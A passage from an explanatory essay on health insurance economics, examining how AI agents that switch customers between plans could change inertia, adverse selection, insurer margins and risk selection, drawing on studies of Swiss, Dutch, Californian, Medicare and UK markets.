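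Liu and Zou estimated that giving every customer the cheapest deductible by default would save consumers about CHF 2.3 billion a year. It would also cost insurers money, because healthy people with low deductibles currently pay for cover they don't use. In 2019, insurers' total margin would have fallen from CHF 3.0 billion to CHF 1.8 billion. To restore it, they would have had to raise the base premium by 3.9%, or CHF 163 per customer. From 2019 to 2022, the required increase ranged from 3.1% to 3.9%.

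This increase may be too low. Liu and Zou hold medical spending constant and define the margin as premiums minus the part of the medical bills that the insurer pays, so any saving for customers reduces the margin by the same amount. The saving for existing customers in 2019 was CHF 2.5 billion, so margins should have fallen by that much, not by 1.1 billion. Replacing the full 2.5 billion would take about CHF 361 per customer, or almost 9% of the average premium. Customers as a group would then save only if higher deductibles led them to use less care.

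On either figure, better choices mostly move money between customers. A man with diabetes who has always had the lowest deductible, the right one for him, would pay a higher premium and get nothing in return. His healthy neighbour would save far more by moving to the highest deductible than she would lose to the higher premium. But rising premiums wouldn't drive the man's low-deductible cover out of the market. The discount for a high deductible is capped, so insurers can't charge the whole cost of sick customers to people with low deductibles, and the higher base premium applies to everyone. If all Swiss customers had perfect agents, premiums would probably rise once, a much milder result than in the simulation of Handel's firm.

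Inertia is strong compared with selection when Dutch customers make a similar choice on their own. Croes, Schut and Varkevisser (2024), in *Adverse selection and consumer inertia*, examined the years from 2013 to 2018, when adults could add up to €500 to their compulsory deductible for an average discount of €232. Changing it usually took one phone call or a tick in a box on the insurer's website. Sicker people did avoid the extra deductible, and in 2018 only 0.8% of those with costs above about €22,000 had chosen it. But only 12.7% of people with almost no costs had chosen it, although most of the others were giving up the discount for nothing.

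In Croes and colleagues' statistical model, a person's deductible last year affected this year's choice far more than a change in their medical costs did. The study included only people who had kept the same health plan for all six years, who are probably more inert than the average customer. The economist Mark Pauly, whom they quote, observed decades ago that slight adverse selection may be enough to unravel a market, but that "only a little bit of consumer inertia is needed to reinstate it". In the top-up example, a switching cost of just over $100 is enough to keep the middle group insured. Software that leaves only a little inertia might therefore do much less harm than software that removes it all.

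### When removing frictions helps

The same software could improve one market and damage another. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn (2018), in *Information Frictions and Adverse Selection*, worked out what the result depends on. They split the amount a person is willing to pay for cover into three parts:

willingness to pay = surplus + expected cost + friction

Surplus is the value of the protection beyond the expected claims, such as the $300 in the top-up example. Friction is anything that makes a person willing to pay more or less for cover than it is worth to them. It is positive for someone who buys too much cover because they misunderstand the cheaper plan, and negative for someone who doesn't realise what the cover would pay for. A switching cost of $600 acts as a friction of +$600 for a customer who already has the policy.

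Their main result concerns marginal customers, the people for whom the premium exactly equals their willingness to pay. Write s, c and f for surplus, expected cost and friction, and let E and cov stand for averages and covariances among these customers only. If a policy slightly reduces everyone's friction, then

change in coverage = −η × [E(f) − cov(c, f) × g/Q]

change in welfare = E(s) × change in coverage − cov(s, f) × g

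Here Q is the share of people who have the cover, g measures how many customers are at the margin, and η is the number of extra buyers that a small subsidy would attract.

In the formulas, reducing friction has three effects. First, if marginal customers overvalue the cover, so that E(f) is positive, it works like a tax on insurance and some of them drop out. Second, it changes who buys. Among people willing to pay the same amount, those with large frictions tend to have low expected costs, which makes cov(c, f) negative. As frictions fall, these low-cost customers leave, higher-cost ones take their place, and the premium rises. Third, some of the new buyers may have more surplus to gain than the people they replace, in which case cov(s, f) is also negative and the better match between people and plans raises welfare.

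In a market where too few people have cover, removing frictions helps if the gain from better matching outweighs the loss from lower coverage. That is more likely when people differ a lot in how much they value protection and only a little in what they cost. In the top-up example, everyone has the same surplus of $300, so there is no gain from matching and removing inertia can only do harm. The result would be different if all three groups expected claims of $1,200, but one couldn't use the policy's doctors and valued it at only $900. With agents, that group would leave. The premium would stay at $1,200, nobody else would be affected, and each departure would save $300 that was being wasted on unsuitable cover.

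Handel and colleagues then measured the three parts at another large employer, with more than 35,000 employees. Staff chose between a plan with no cost-sharing and one with a $3,750 family deductible and a $6,250 cap on what a family could pay for care each year. A survey linked to each person's claims showed what employees misunderstood about the plans. Frictions added an average of $1,787 to what families would pay for the generous plan. The surplus from its extra protection was small, but families' costs varied widely. The researchers used these estimates to simulate a competitive market in which families have the high-deductible plan and can buy the extra cover separately, much like the top-up policy.

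| Frictions removed | Families with generous cover | Premium for the extra cover | Change in welfare per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | $5,551 | – |
| 20% | 81.9% | $5,611 | −$4.96 |
| 50% | 73.7% | $5,741 | −$16.04 |
| 80% | 51.7% | $6,035 | −$36.63 |
| 100% | 9.1% | $6,250 | −$47.01 |

The generous plan loses 11 percentage points of market share when the first half of the frictions is removed, and almost 43 when the last fifth is removed. By then the extra cover costs as much as the most a family could have to pay without it, so the remaining buyers must be almost certain to reach that limit. Risk adjustment could prevent much of this collapse. The welfare loss is small even though the market nearly disappears, because these families had little to gain from the extra protection. The loss would be far larger if the basic plan had no cap on what a family pays, or if families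 were more afraid of large bills.

Frictions can also keep people out of insurance. Handel and colleagues note that this may be happening in the ACA marketplaces, where some people eligible for subsidized cover don't take it. An agent that enrolled a healthy 25-year-old who had never looked at such a plan would lower the pool's average cost. Handel and colleagues also expect better choices to do less harm in Medicare's drug plans, because costs vary less when a plan covers only prescriptions, and because risk adjustment can predict drug use fairly well.

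### How far a perfect agent fits these simulations

The simulated choices in these studies differ somewhat from those a perfect switching agent would make. Liu and Zou's default picks each deductible using the medical spending that actually followed, including the cost of accidents no agent could foresee, so the CHF 2.3 billion is an upper limit on what consumers could save before premiums respond. Handel and colleagues instead base each family's choice on costs predicted from past diagnoses and claims, which is closer to what an agent could do. But an agent with access to its user's email could predict costs better, so sorting by risk could be stronger than in their simulation without frictions.

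The agent's objective also matters. In the top-up example, customers count the $300 that peace of mind is worth to them, but an agent might only minimise expected spending. With a switching cost of $300, it would move the healthiest out at a premium of $1,200, as they would have wanted. At $1,600 it would also move the middle group out, because the premium is $400 above their expected claims, even though they lose only $100 by staying once peace of mind is counted. Ignoring the value of protection has the same effect on the pool as cutting everyone's switching cost by $300. It also harms the agent's users, who lose cover they would have chosen to keep.

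The studies also remove different obstacles. Handel reduced the inertia that keeps people in an old plan. Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn assumed that everyone makes an active choice, and removed misunderstandings and the expected hassle of a high-deductible plan. A good agent would address all of these obstacles at once. The simulation by Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn also reduces every family's friction by the same proportion, so it does not directly show what would happen if a quarter of customers had excellent agents and the rest had none.

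In Handel and colleagues' model, insurers can change their premiums but not their plans. Real insurers facing thousands of agents would surely change both. The model also sets premiums equal to average claims, so it leaves out the profit insurers make on inert customers, which is the main reason Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky found the opposite result for California.

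## How constant switching can lower premiums

Actual premiums, unlike those in the simulations of collapsing plans, include a margin, which is what remains after claims and running costs. Switching can raise the claims part of a premium, because healthy customers leave generous plans. It can also lower the margin, because overcharging becomes riskier. Whether premiums rise or fall depends on which change is larger.

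### How insurers earn money from inertia

Suppose an insurer charges a monthly premium P, and each customer costs it c a month. If it raises the premium by $1, it collects another dollar from everyone who stays but loses the margin, P − c, on everyone who leaves. Write ℓ for the share of customers who leave over an extra dollar. Profit is highest when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens when

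P − c = 1/ℓ

If 1% of customers would leave over a dollar, the most profitable margin is $100 a month. If 2% would leave, it is $50.

Now suppose that 5% of customers with switching agents would leave over a dollar, compared with 1% of those without. When a quarter of the insurer's customers have agents, ℓ averages 2% and the margin falls from $100 to $50. When everyone has an agent, it falls to $20. The first quarter of customers to get agents therefore lower the margin by $50, and the other three-quarters lower it by only $30 more. If the insurer has to charge everyone the same premium, people without agents get the lower price too.

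Unravelling can follow the opposite pattern. In the simulation by Handel, Kolstad and Spinnewijn, generous cover lost most of its customers when the last fifth of frictions disappeared. A moderate amount of switching might therefore bring much of the benefit of competition before it does much damage. This assumes that healthy and sick customers are about equally likely to use agents. In the top-up example, the healthiest group emptied when only one customer in nine had an agent, because all of those customers were healthy.

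The formula also assumes that people who leave cost as much to insure as people who stay. Under community rating the leavers are often healthier, so the insurer loses more than its average margin with each departure. This loss gives the insurer a reason to keep the premium a little lower than the formula suggests.

Price walking is another way to profit from inertia. Suppose a household's cover costs $500 a year, and three-quarters of new customers renew once, even at $600, before leaving. The insurer can sell the first year for $425, because it expects to earn back the $75 loss on each new customer from renewals (three-quarters of $100). The average premium is still $500, but people who renew subsidize those who leave after a year. Inertia raises the average premium in this example only if competition for new customers is too weak to turn all the profit from renewals into discounts.

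In the ACA marketplaces and Medicare's drug programme, a plan's premium doesn't depend on how long a customer has been enrolled. An insurer can still start with a low premium, attract many customers and then raise the premium for all of them.

### California's marketplace

Some of the best evidence on how much of a premium comes from inertia is from California. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) uses records of nearly ten million plan choices in the state's ACA marketplace from 2014 to 2018. Four insurers covered 89% of customers, which gave them considerable power over prices. Comparing plans was fairly easy because the state requires all plans in a metal tier to have the same cost-sharing.

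79% of customers who renewed their cover kept the same plan, although premiums changed considerably. Insurers seem to have taken advantage of this. Plans with a market share ten percentage points larger had premium increases about 1.3 percentage points higher the following year, after allowing for differences between insurers and regions.

To separate inertia from satisfaction, Saltzman and colleagues relied on new customers, who all have to make an active choice when they join. For example, they could compare people who had a Health Net silver plan in 2014 with people who became eligible in 2015. Both groups could buy the same plans in 2015, but only the first group already had one. If far more of the first group chose the Health Net plan, inertia probably explains much of the difference. Anthem provided another comparison when it left 16 of the state's 19 pricing regions in 2018. Its customers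 in those regions had to choose again, while those in the other three could stay.

The estimated switching cost was $2,324 a year, or 44% of the average premium. That is more than the roughly $1,630 a year that the average household paid after subsidies, and it is hard to explain by the time spent on paperwork. Attachment to doctors also explained little of it. The switching cost was about $1,500 for adults under 35 and $3,700 for those over 55, so an agent that everyone used would reduce inertia most among older customers, who tend to have higher claims.

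Saltzman and colleagues then simulated a marketplace in which nobody has a switching cost and insurers set premiums to maximize profit. They repeated the simulation without risk adjustment, without market power, and without either. To remove market power, they set premiums so that every plan made zero profit.

| Setting | Monthly premium with inertia | Monthly premium without inertia | Change in premium | Change in enrolment | Yearly welfare gain per eligible person |
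|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market power and risk adjustment, as in the real marketplace | $442 | $384 | −13.2% | −3.1% | $902 |
| No risk adjustment | $369 | $329 | −10.9% | −3.0% | $658 |
| No market power | $397 | $394 | −0.9% | −3.3% | $547 |
| Neither | $384 | $373 | −2.9% | −2.4% | $250 |

In the real marketplace's setting, nearly all of the fall in premiums comes from insurers cutting prices. If customers chose again while every plan's price stayed the same, the average premium would drop by only $2, from $442 to $440. After insurers respond, it drops by $58. About 28% of customers end up in a different plan. Most people get a lower premium without switching, because insurers cut prices to keep customers who would otherwise leave.

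Adverse selection does get slightly worse, with the combined share of gold and platinum plans falling from 10.3% to 8.4%. Without risk adjustment, inertia does little to protect these plans. Their share is then about 1% even with inertia, and the platinum premium is $1,194 a month instead of $540.

The $902 gain combines $488 for consumers and $489 in lower government spending, minus $221 in lost profits. Saltzman and colleagues count each dollar of government spending as $1.30, because taxes have economic costs of their own. Without that weighting, the gain would be $756.

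Most of the savings from lower premiums go to taxpayers, because subsidies shrink when the benchmark plan becomes cheaper. The average premium falls by $58 a month, but the part that customers pay themselves falls by only $11. Customers would gain $470 by choosing better plans at the old prices, and the price cuts add only $18 to that.

The 3.1% fall in enrolment comes from people who keep their cover out of habit and, without that inertia, would decide it isn't worth the price. Their departure is a gain in the model, but it would be a loss if they underestimate how much insurance benefits their health. An agent that only minimises spending could make the same mistake for them. If each customer received a fixed subsidy that didn't shrink when premiums fell, enrolment would drop by only 1.3%. Premiums would also fall less, by about 9%, because fixed subsidies already make insurers compete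 harder on price.

Customer turnover also limits how much insurers can earn from inertia. About 26% of customers leave the marketplace each year because they lose eligibility, for instance when a new job comes with health cover, and the newcomers who replace them make active choices. In a simulated marketplace without this turnover, removing inertia would lower premiums by 16.8%.

### Whether inertia is a mistake or a real cost

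The welfare figures in the table treat all inertia as error, but some customers benefit from staying. A patient who likes her doctor, for example, may have a good reason to keep a plan that costs $40 more. Saltzman and colleagues therefore varied the share of inertia that reflects real drawbacks of switching. If all of it does, removing inertia in the actual marketplace produces a loss of $204 instead of a gain of $902. Removing it still produces a gain as long as no more than about 81% of inertia reflects real drawbacks. Without market power or risk adjustment, that limit falls to about a quarter.

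This test undervalues a switching agent in one respect, because it counts whatever staying was worth to people as a loss when they switch. That is reasonable for a patient who has to find a new doctor, but less so for paperwork, which an agent can do for its user. The welfare effect of an agent therefore depends partly on why people stay with their insurer, which the California data don't show.

The model also leaves out some of the ways insurers could respond. Its insurers look only one year ahead, so they never set a low premium now to raise it later. They cannot leave the marketplace either. If thinner margins drove out one of the four large insurers, the other three could charge more, and some of the 13.2% reduction in premiums would disappear.

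### Medicare's drug plans

Medicare's drug programme, Part D, began in 2006 with at least 27 stand-alone plans competing in every state, but the average premium rose by 63% in three years. Drug costs don't explain the increase, since the cost of the basic benefit per member rose by only 1.8% between 2007 and 2010.

Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017), in *The impact of consumer inattention on insurer pricing*, argue that insurers were profiting from members who had stopped comparing plans. Using records from New Jersey, they modelled each member's decision in two steps. Members compare plans only after something prompts them to reconsider, such as a new illness or a change in their own plan. Changes in other companies' plans did much less to prompt them. If an insurer cut its premium, few of its rivals' members would therefore notice.

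Ho and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone chose a plan again each year, without getting any better at choosing. Members would save an average of $1,050 over three years, and the government would save $1.3 billion, or about 1% of what it spent on subsidies for these members. An agent could help lower premiums just by comparing plans regularly, even if it sometimes missed the best one.

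A saving of $350 a year is very large when annual premiums in the programme were about $400 to $500. The estimate comes from a model in which insurers don't plan ahead. In practice, they may "invest" in new members by offering low premiums and "harvest" the profits later. If members always left before then, insurers would have less reason to offer the low premiums. Ho and colleagues accept that such behaviour would change their predictions, but still expect substantial savings in the long run.

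Less inertia might even reduce adverse selection in Part D. *Regulation of Insurance with Adverse Selection and Switching Costs* (Polyakova, 2015) studied about a million members who joined between 2006 and 2009 and estimated a switching cost of around $1,000. Basic plans at the time had a "donut hole", a range of yearly drug spending in which the member paid everything. More generous plans covered part of this gap and attracted sicker members, whose expected drug spending was $563 a year higher than in basic plans. When Polyakova removed inertia from the model, the difference fell to $416.

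The result is the opposite of Handel's because inertia preserves whatever mix of customers a plan already had. At the firm Handel studied, that mix helped keep the generous plan viable. In Part D, sick and healthy members had sorted themselves into different plans early on, and inertia kept them apart after prices and benefits changed.

Polyakova also simulated a rule that filled the donut hole in every plan, which left the two more generous types of plan with nearly the same benefits. With inertia, members of the formerly most generous plans still had expected costs $342 higher than members of the formerly basic ones. Without inertia, members' expected costs were about $1,950 in every type of plan. A member with diabetes who had paid extra for cover in the donut hole would no longer have a reason to, but someone would have to notice this before she switched plans.

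Polyakova estimates that better matching between members and plans was worth about $455 a year per person, and that the resulting changes in premiums added only $10. Polyakova predicts premiums from plan features and past claims, so the $10 leaves out the fall in insurers' margins that Ho and colleagues measured. If the switching cost is real and the policy removes it, as an agent might remove paperwork, the total gain rises to $621.

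### The UK's ban on price walking

Insurers can make more use of customers' inertia when they price each customer individually. The FCA found that most of the UK home and motor insurers it studied used complex techniques to identify the people least likely to switch, and factored this into their prices. It estimated in 2019 that six million customers who didn't shop around would save about £1.2 billion a year if they paid the average premium for their risk, according to Insurance Age's *FCA considers ban on dual pricing practices*. In such a market, a neighbour's switching agent doesn't lower the premium of a customer who stays with her insurer, and may make it easier to identify her as someone who will pay more.

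Since January 2022, UK home and motor insurers have not been allowed to offer renewing customers a higher price than they would offer equivalent new customers. FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the rule's effects in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, using policies sold between 2019 and early 2024 by 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers.

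In home insurance, the average price for new customers rose from £177 to £222 while the price for existing customers stayed at about £272, so the gap nearly halved, from £95 to £49. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences in risk or in the cost of serving customers. When the FCA looked into individual firms, it mostly found technical errors or acceptable explanations.

Motor insurance needs a different test, because renewing drivers are on average much safer than new customers and ought to pay less. Before the ban, they paid only £21 less. Afterwards, the average price rose by £111 for new customers and by £23 for existing ones, widening the gap to £109. Repair costs were also rising quickly, so much of the increase for new customers would probably have happened without the ban.

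Because the ban applied to all insurers, Chan and colleagues had no unaffected insurers to use as a comparison. Instead, they measured how steeply the margin on each group of policies had risen with each extra year a customer stayed, and checked whether prices changed more where the rise had been steeper. They estimate that the ban lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy. Over ten years, that would save customers about £1.6 billion, with a plausible range of £163 million to £3 billion. The effect on home premiums was too small or too uncertain to detect.

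An average saving of £6.63 is tiny compared with the changes in what new and existing customers paid relative to each other. The example of the $425 and $600 premiums works out roughly the same way if a rule makes both prices $500. People who renew pay less, people who used to switch every year lose their discount, and the average hardly changes. Agents that moved everyone each year would probably have much the same effect, since nobody would be left paying the higher renewal price that funds the discounts.

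The evaluation's evidence on margins is less clear. After the ban, the average price of a core home policy rose from £218 to £230 and average expected claims rose from £92 to £138, so the gap between them shrank from £126 to £92. But claims costs were rising across the market, and several firms had changed how they calculated expected claims, so the ban may explain only a small part of the decline.

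Chan and colleagues used attrition as a stand-in for switching. It fell among long-standing customers and rose among recent ones, as the FCA had expected. Long-standing customers had less to gain by leaving, and new rules also made it easier to cancel automatic renewal.

Insurers may also have responded by offering less cover. Chan and colleagues found higher cover limits but higher compulsory excesses (the UK term for deductibles) in motor policies, and couldn't say whether quality had improved or declined overall. They saw no sign that core policies had lost features. James Daley, managing director of Fairer Finance, disagreed, citing research showing that the number of "essentials" policies had tripled. An agent that compared only prices would push insurers further toward offering less cover.

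The ban makes it less worthwhile for customers to leave, so insurers should spend less on replacing them, whereas constant switching makes insurers spend more. Suppose an insurer spends £60 on commission and administration to win a customer. If she stays for four years, her premiums need to cover £15 of that each year, but if she leaves after one year, they need to cover the full £60. For drivers to benefit, constant switching would have to cut insurers' margins by more than the extra £45 a year, or agents would have to make customers much cheaper to win.

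### Why Handel's firm and California point in opposite directions

The most important difference between Handel's simulation and the California model is how premiums are set. Handel's premiums included no profit from inertia that competition could remove, so switching could only change who was in each plan. Removing market power from the California model makes it more like Handel's and reduces the fall in premiums from 13.2% to 0.9%.

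The two studies also differ in risk adjustment, which keeps the premiums of California's generous plans closer to those of basic ones but was absent from Handel's simulation. Without market power or risk adjustment, the welfare gain in California is only $250, and it becomes a loss if more than about a quarter of inertia is a real cost. Under those conditions, the studies largely agree.

Subsidies explain part of the remaining gap. Almost 88% of California's customers received subsidies, which protected them from a general rise in premiums and kept many healthy people insured. Subsidies also add to the gain in the real marketplace, because the government pays less when premiums fall. In the setting without market power or risk adjustment, silver premiums rise slightly when inertia disappears, and government spending goes up by $130 per eligible person.

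An employer that offers a few plans and bases each premium on that plan's own claims is much like Handel's firm. Part D and ACA marketplaces with a handful of strong insurers are closer to California. Other ACA regions have only one insurer. In parts of rural northern California, for example, customers could choose from as few as five plans, all from the same company. An agent could still find the best of the five, but it couldn't switch its user to a rival, so the insurer would have little reason to cut its margin.

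A market can also change from one type to the other. If agents pushed insurers' margins in an ACA marketplace close to zero, further switching could barely lower premiums, but healthy and sick customers would keep sorting themselves into different plans. The simulations without market power would then describe the market better, and customers would depend more on risk adjustment to keep generous plans affordable.

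## How insurers select customers and what risk adjustment can correct

Insurers that have to accept sick customers at the ordinary price can still influence who joins. They decide which drugs and hospitals a plan covers, where to advertise and which sales earn a commission. AI agents that switch insurers could make some of these decisions matter more, because an agent can read a long drug list that its user would not.

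### What a customer is worth to an insurer

Before running costs, an insurer's expected profit on a customer is

profit = premium + risk adjustment − expected claims

Risk adjustment reduces what an insurer receives for a healthy customer. The reduction depends on her *risk score*, which is her predicted cost divided by the market average. *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection* (Shepard, 2022) describes a simple rule from Massachusetts, under which the insurer ends up with the premium multiplied by the score. For example, if the premium is $6,000 a year and her score is 0.5, the insurer ends up with $3,000.

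| Customer | Risk score | Risk adjustment | Expected claims | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young cyclist | 0.3 | −$4,200 | $1,500 | $300 |
| Man with diabetes | 1.9 | +$5,400 | $10,900 | $500 |
| Woman with multiple sclerosis | 4.5 | +$21,000 | $30,000 | −$3,000 |

The insurer gains from attracting any customer whose profit exceeds the cost of attracting them. Without risk adjustment, it would make $4,500 on the cyclist and lose $4,900 on the man with diabetes. With risk adjustment, the man with diabetes is the most profitable of the three, but the insurer still loses $3,000 on the woman with multiple sclerosis. It can't refuse her, but it can make its plan less attractive to her than a rival's.

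Constant switching makes it less worthwhile for insurers to spend money attracting customers. If the man with diabetes stays for five years, the insurer can spend up to $2,500 to win him, but only $500 if his agent moves him after a year. However, switching could make changes to the plan itself a more effective way to select customers. Many customers now renew without noticing that a drug has become more expensive, but agents would notice and could move most of the patients who take it.

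### How a risk score is built

In 2015 the ACA's risk adjustment formula had 128 factors: 18 combinations of age and sex, 91 chronic conditions and 19 interactions between conditions (Geruso, Layton and Prinz, 2017, *Screening in Contract Design*). CMS gives each factor a weight based on how much it adds to average costs, and a person's score is the sum of the weights that apply to her. If her age and sex count for 0.4 and her diabetes for 0.9, her score is 1.3. Since 2018 the formula has also included some prescriptions.

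Medicare uses a similar formula to pay the private plans in Medicare Advantage, but it bases each year's score on the previous year's diagnoses. If a member learns in March 2026 that she has heart failure, her plan receives nothing extra for it until 2027. The ACA formula uses diagnoses from the same year, so a diagnosis in March counts toward that year's score, although the insurer doesn't learn its final transfer until the following summer. The ACA formula also requires a doctor to record the condition on a claim while the patient is with that insurer. A woman with diabetes who switches insurers in January therefore has no score for it until she sees a doctor about it.

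People enrolled for only part of the year are harder to score. Their scores count in proportion to their months of enrollment, while their claims may all come at once. Suppose a man joins in October, has a $30,000 operation in November and leaves at the end of the year. If his score is 3 and the premium is $500 a month, his insurer receives $4,500 for the three months and loses $25,500. CMS has added an allowance for adults who have a recorded condition and are enrolled for six months or less. It is based on the average extra cost of such people, so it is far too small for someone who joined because he needed an operation.

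No formula can predict most medical spending, and it doesn't have to. If nobody can foresee a car crash, nobody can choose a plan because of it. The trouble comes from costs that a customer or an insurer can predict and the formula misses. When Medicare introduced its diagnosis-based formula, the scores explained about 11% of the variation in the next year's spending. Insurers could predict at least 20% to 25%, according to research cited by Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*

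A switching agent with access to its user's email and medical records might predict more than either. Suppose it finds a fertility clinic appointment in January and, during the November enrolment period, picks the plan that best covers fertility drugs. The formula that Geruso and colleagues studied had no factor for fertility treatment, so the new insurer would get no compensation for it. The agent might also know that its user's cancer has come back, that she is about to start a more expensive drug, or that she will only go to one particular hospital. Even when the formula includes her diagnosis, the insurer receives the average cost of everyone who has it.

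### Drug lists and hospital networks

Patients with a chronic illness usually know which drugs they will need next year, so an insurer can discourage them from enrolling by making those drugs expensive or hard to get. ACA rules require plans to cover at least one drug in each class, but in 2015 they didn't set the share of the cost that a plan could charge patients.

To find out whether insurers took advantage of this, Geruso and colleagues first used claims records to estimate what patients taking each class of drug would cost an ACA insurer and what the insurer would receive for them. For most classes, the two amounts were close. Patients who took a drug for angina cost about $24,000 a year and brought in about $25,000, so an insurer had no reason to avoid them. Patients who took biological response modifiers, a class that includes the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, cost $61,000 and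 brought in $47,000.

Geruso and colleagues then compared the drug lists of 501 ACA marketplace plans with those of about 3,200 plans run by large employers. These employers pay their staff's claims themselves and don't compete for members, so they have little reason to deter sick people. ACA plans were stricter overall, and especially strict with drugs used by unprofitable patients. For the 5% of drug classes whose users lost insurers the most money, ACA plans were about 30 percentage points more likely to restrict access, relative both to other drugs in the same plan and to the same drugs in employer plans. They did this by putting the drugs in the most expensive tier, requiring prior approval or leaving them off the list. A patient could owe more than $1,000 a month until she reached the yearly limit on her own spending.

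Insurers restricted even cheap drugs, including generics, if the patients who took them tended to be unprofitable for other reasons, so high drug prices alone don't explain the pattern. A $20 prescription, for example, can indicate that a patient will later have hospital bills. The restrictions were strongest for the most popular drugs in a class, which patients are most likely to look up when they compare plans. Switching agents would look up every drug, so an insurer that covered an unprofitable class generously would attract even more of those patients and have a stronger reason to restrict coverage.

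Insurers can also select customers through the hospitals they cover. Before the ACA, Massachusetts had an exchange on which plans were nearly identical except for their networks of doctors and hospitals. In 2012 one large plan, Network Health, dropped Partners, the group that included the state's two most prestigious hospitals. Shepard found that about 45% of the plan's Partners patients left, more than six times the usual rate. The people who left had cost 108% more than those who stayed, and still cost 60% more after risk adjustment, so the plan was better off without them. Microeconomic Insights' *Hospital Network Competition and Adverse Selection* reports that the plan's average cost per member fell by 26%. By 2014 all but one of the exchange's insurers had dropped Partners.

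Some of these patients were sicker than their scores suggested, which a better formula could correct, but some were expensive because they used expensive hospitals. Suppose two 50-year-old women have the same heart condition and the same score. One lives next door to a star hospital, goes there, and costs $12,000 a year, while the other uses a community hospital and costs $9,000. If their insurers receive $10,500 for each, a plan that covers the star hospital loses $1,500 on the first woman, and a plan that doesn't cover it gains $1,500 on the second. Shepard estimated that distance to a Partners hospital accounted for 56% to 69% of the explainable differences in demand for Partners, while the information used in risk adjustment accounted for only 2% to 8%.

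It isn't clear that a regulator should compensate insurers for such preferences. Partners patients who stayed with Network Health cost about 30% less after it dropped the Partners hospitals, because they got care elsewhere and used less of it. Shepard estimates that patients valued access to Partners at much less than it cost, so excluding the hospitals was efficient at the prices they charged. The exclusion was still a serious loss for a patient who needed a specialist there. Switching agents would send more of the people who want a star hospital to the few plans that cover it, and those plans would have to raise their premiums or drop the hospital too.

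### Finding patients whose payments are too high

Better risk adjustment can also give insurers new groups of patients to target. Brown and colleagues show this with an example of three equally common types of patient in Medicare, where the government pays private plans a fixed sum per member. At first, the government pays 8 for every member, the average cost across all three types. It then switches to paying the average cost of each diagnosis group, which is 5 for people without a diagnosis and 9.5 for people with cancer. Finding and attracting healthy people costs a plan 1 per person, and targeting one type of cancer patient costs 2.

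| Patient | Cost of care | Profit before adjustment | Profit after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cancer, having chemotherapy | 13 | −7 | −5.5 |

After the reform, plans pursue people in remission instead of healthy people. The government used to overpay by 3 for each healthy member and now overpays by 3.5 for each member in remission. If the two types of cancer patient cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment falls to 2.5 and the reform saves money. Whether the reform saves money therefore depends on how much costs vary among people with the same risk score, and this variation is greatest among the sick.

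In 2004, Medicare began to make substantial use of diagnoses in setting its payments to private plans. Brown and colleagues used survey and claims data from 1994 to 2006 to compare people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private plan with people who stayed. Before the reform, those who moved had cost $2,847 less in the previous year than those who stayed, and this gap hardly changed afterwards. But the movers' average risk score, which had been 0.305 lower than that of the stayers, rose by 0.106. Plans were now enrolling people who had more diagnoses but cost no more than earlier movers. Their costs had fallen by over $1,200 relative to what their scores predicted. Brown and colleagues found no evidence that the reform had reduced overpayments to the plans.

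Plans can use targeted advertising or benefits to attract people who cost less than the plan is paid to cover them. For example, Hispanic members with a history of heart failure cost on average $3,500 less than Medicare paid for them. An insurer could advertise to them in Spanish and offer a popular heart clinic, without turning anyone else away.

Evidence from later years is mixed. One analysis found about the same amount of selection in 2007 and 2008, and another found less. By then Medicare was paying private plans 13% to 14% more than the same people would have cost in the traditional programme, so almost any new member was profitable and plans had less reason to be selective. Constant switching by agents could give insurers more reason to select by pushing premiums and margins down. An insurer that earns $1,000 on the average customer still makes $300 on someone whose risk adjustment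 is $700 too low. If price competition cuts the average margin to $200, the insurer loses $500 on the same person.

### Commissions and brokers

An insurer can also influence who joins by changing what it pays brokers. In 2016 CMS warned that an insurer would break the ban on discriminating against sick people if it paid a higher commission for bronze plans than for platinum plans because bronze customers tend to be healthier (ThinkAdvisor, *HealthCare.gov Says Some Agent Comp Programs Discriminate*, 2016).

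Commissions can also depend on when a customer signs up. In spring 2022, a new special enrolment period let people on low incomes join ACA plans outside the usual months. Fortune (2022) reported that Bright Health told brokers it would stop paying them for new customers from April 1, and that Oscar, Molina and some Blue Cross Blue Shield plans took similar steps. Insurers had complained that people who joined in special periods cost more. In later comments to regulators, an association of health plans described members who enrolled shortly before an organ transplant or cancer treatment, according to Georgetown CHIR's *Stakeholder Perspectives on CMS' Proposed "Marketplace Integrity" Rule*. A federal rule ended the low-income enrolment period in August 2025, and a law, H.R.1, made the change permanent, according to *New federal rule brings immediate changes to Marketplace enrollment*.

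Insurers used the same tactic in Medicare that autumn, on a larger scale. Humana, UnitedHealthcare, Anthem, Centene and other insurers stopped or cut commissions on some plans, many of them after the annual enrolment period had begun. Some also closed their online enrolment portals to discourage sign-ups, according to STAT News' *Major health insurers like Humana, UnitedHealth are cutting broker commissions* (2025). ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Market Faces Serious Disruption, Key Player Reports* (2025) reported that insurers were facing much higher claims than expected and were worried about plans already on sale.

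Insurers may have made these cuts to enroll fewer people overall, rather than to separate healthy customers from sick ones. If an insurer has priced a plan too low and can't change the price until next year, it loses money on the average new customer. The cuts could even make its pool sicker, because a healthy person may not sign up unless a broker calls, while someone who needs an operation will probably find the plan anyway.

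An agent paid by commission might, like a broker, stop recommending a plan that no longer pays one. An agent paid by its user could ignore the commission, but it would still be unable to enrol the user if the insurer closed its enrolment portal.

Brokers also affect selection because they often learn things about a customer's health that the insurer doesn't know. Liu (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, studied what happens when software changes how brokers spend their time. A large Chinese agency that sells life, health and accident insurance ran a randomized experiment with 11,125 brokers between August and November 2021. The agency notified all of them whenever a potential customer read one of their advertisements on WeChat, a social network. It also gave 5,430 of them an AI prediction, based on the same clicks, of how likely each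 reader was to buy.

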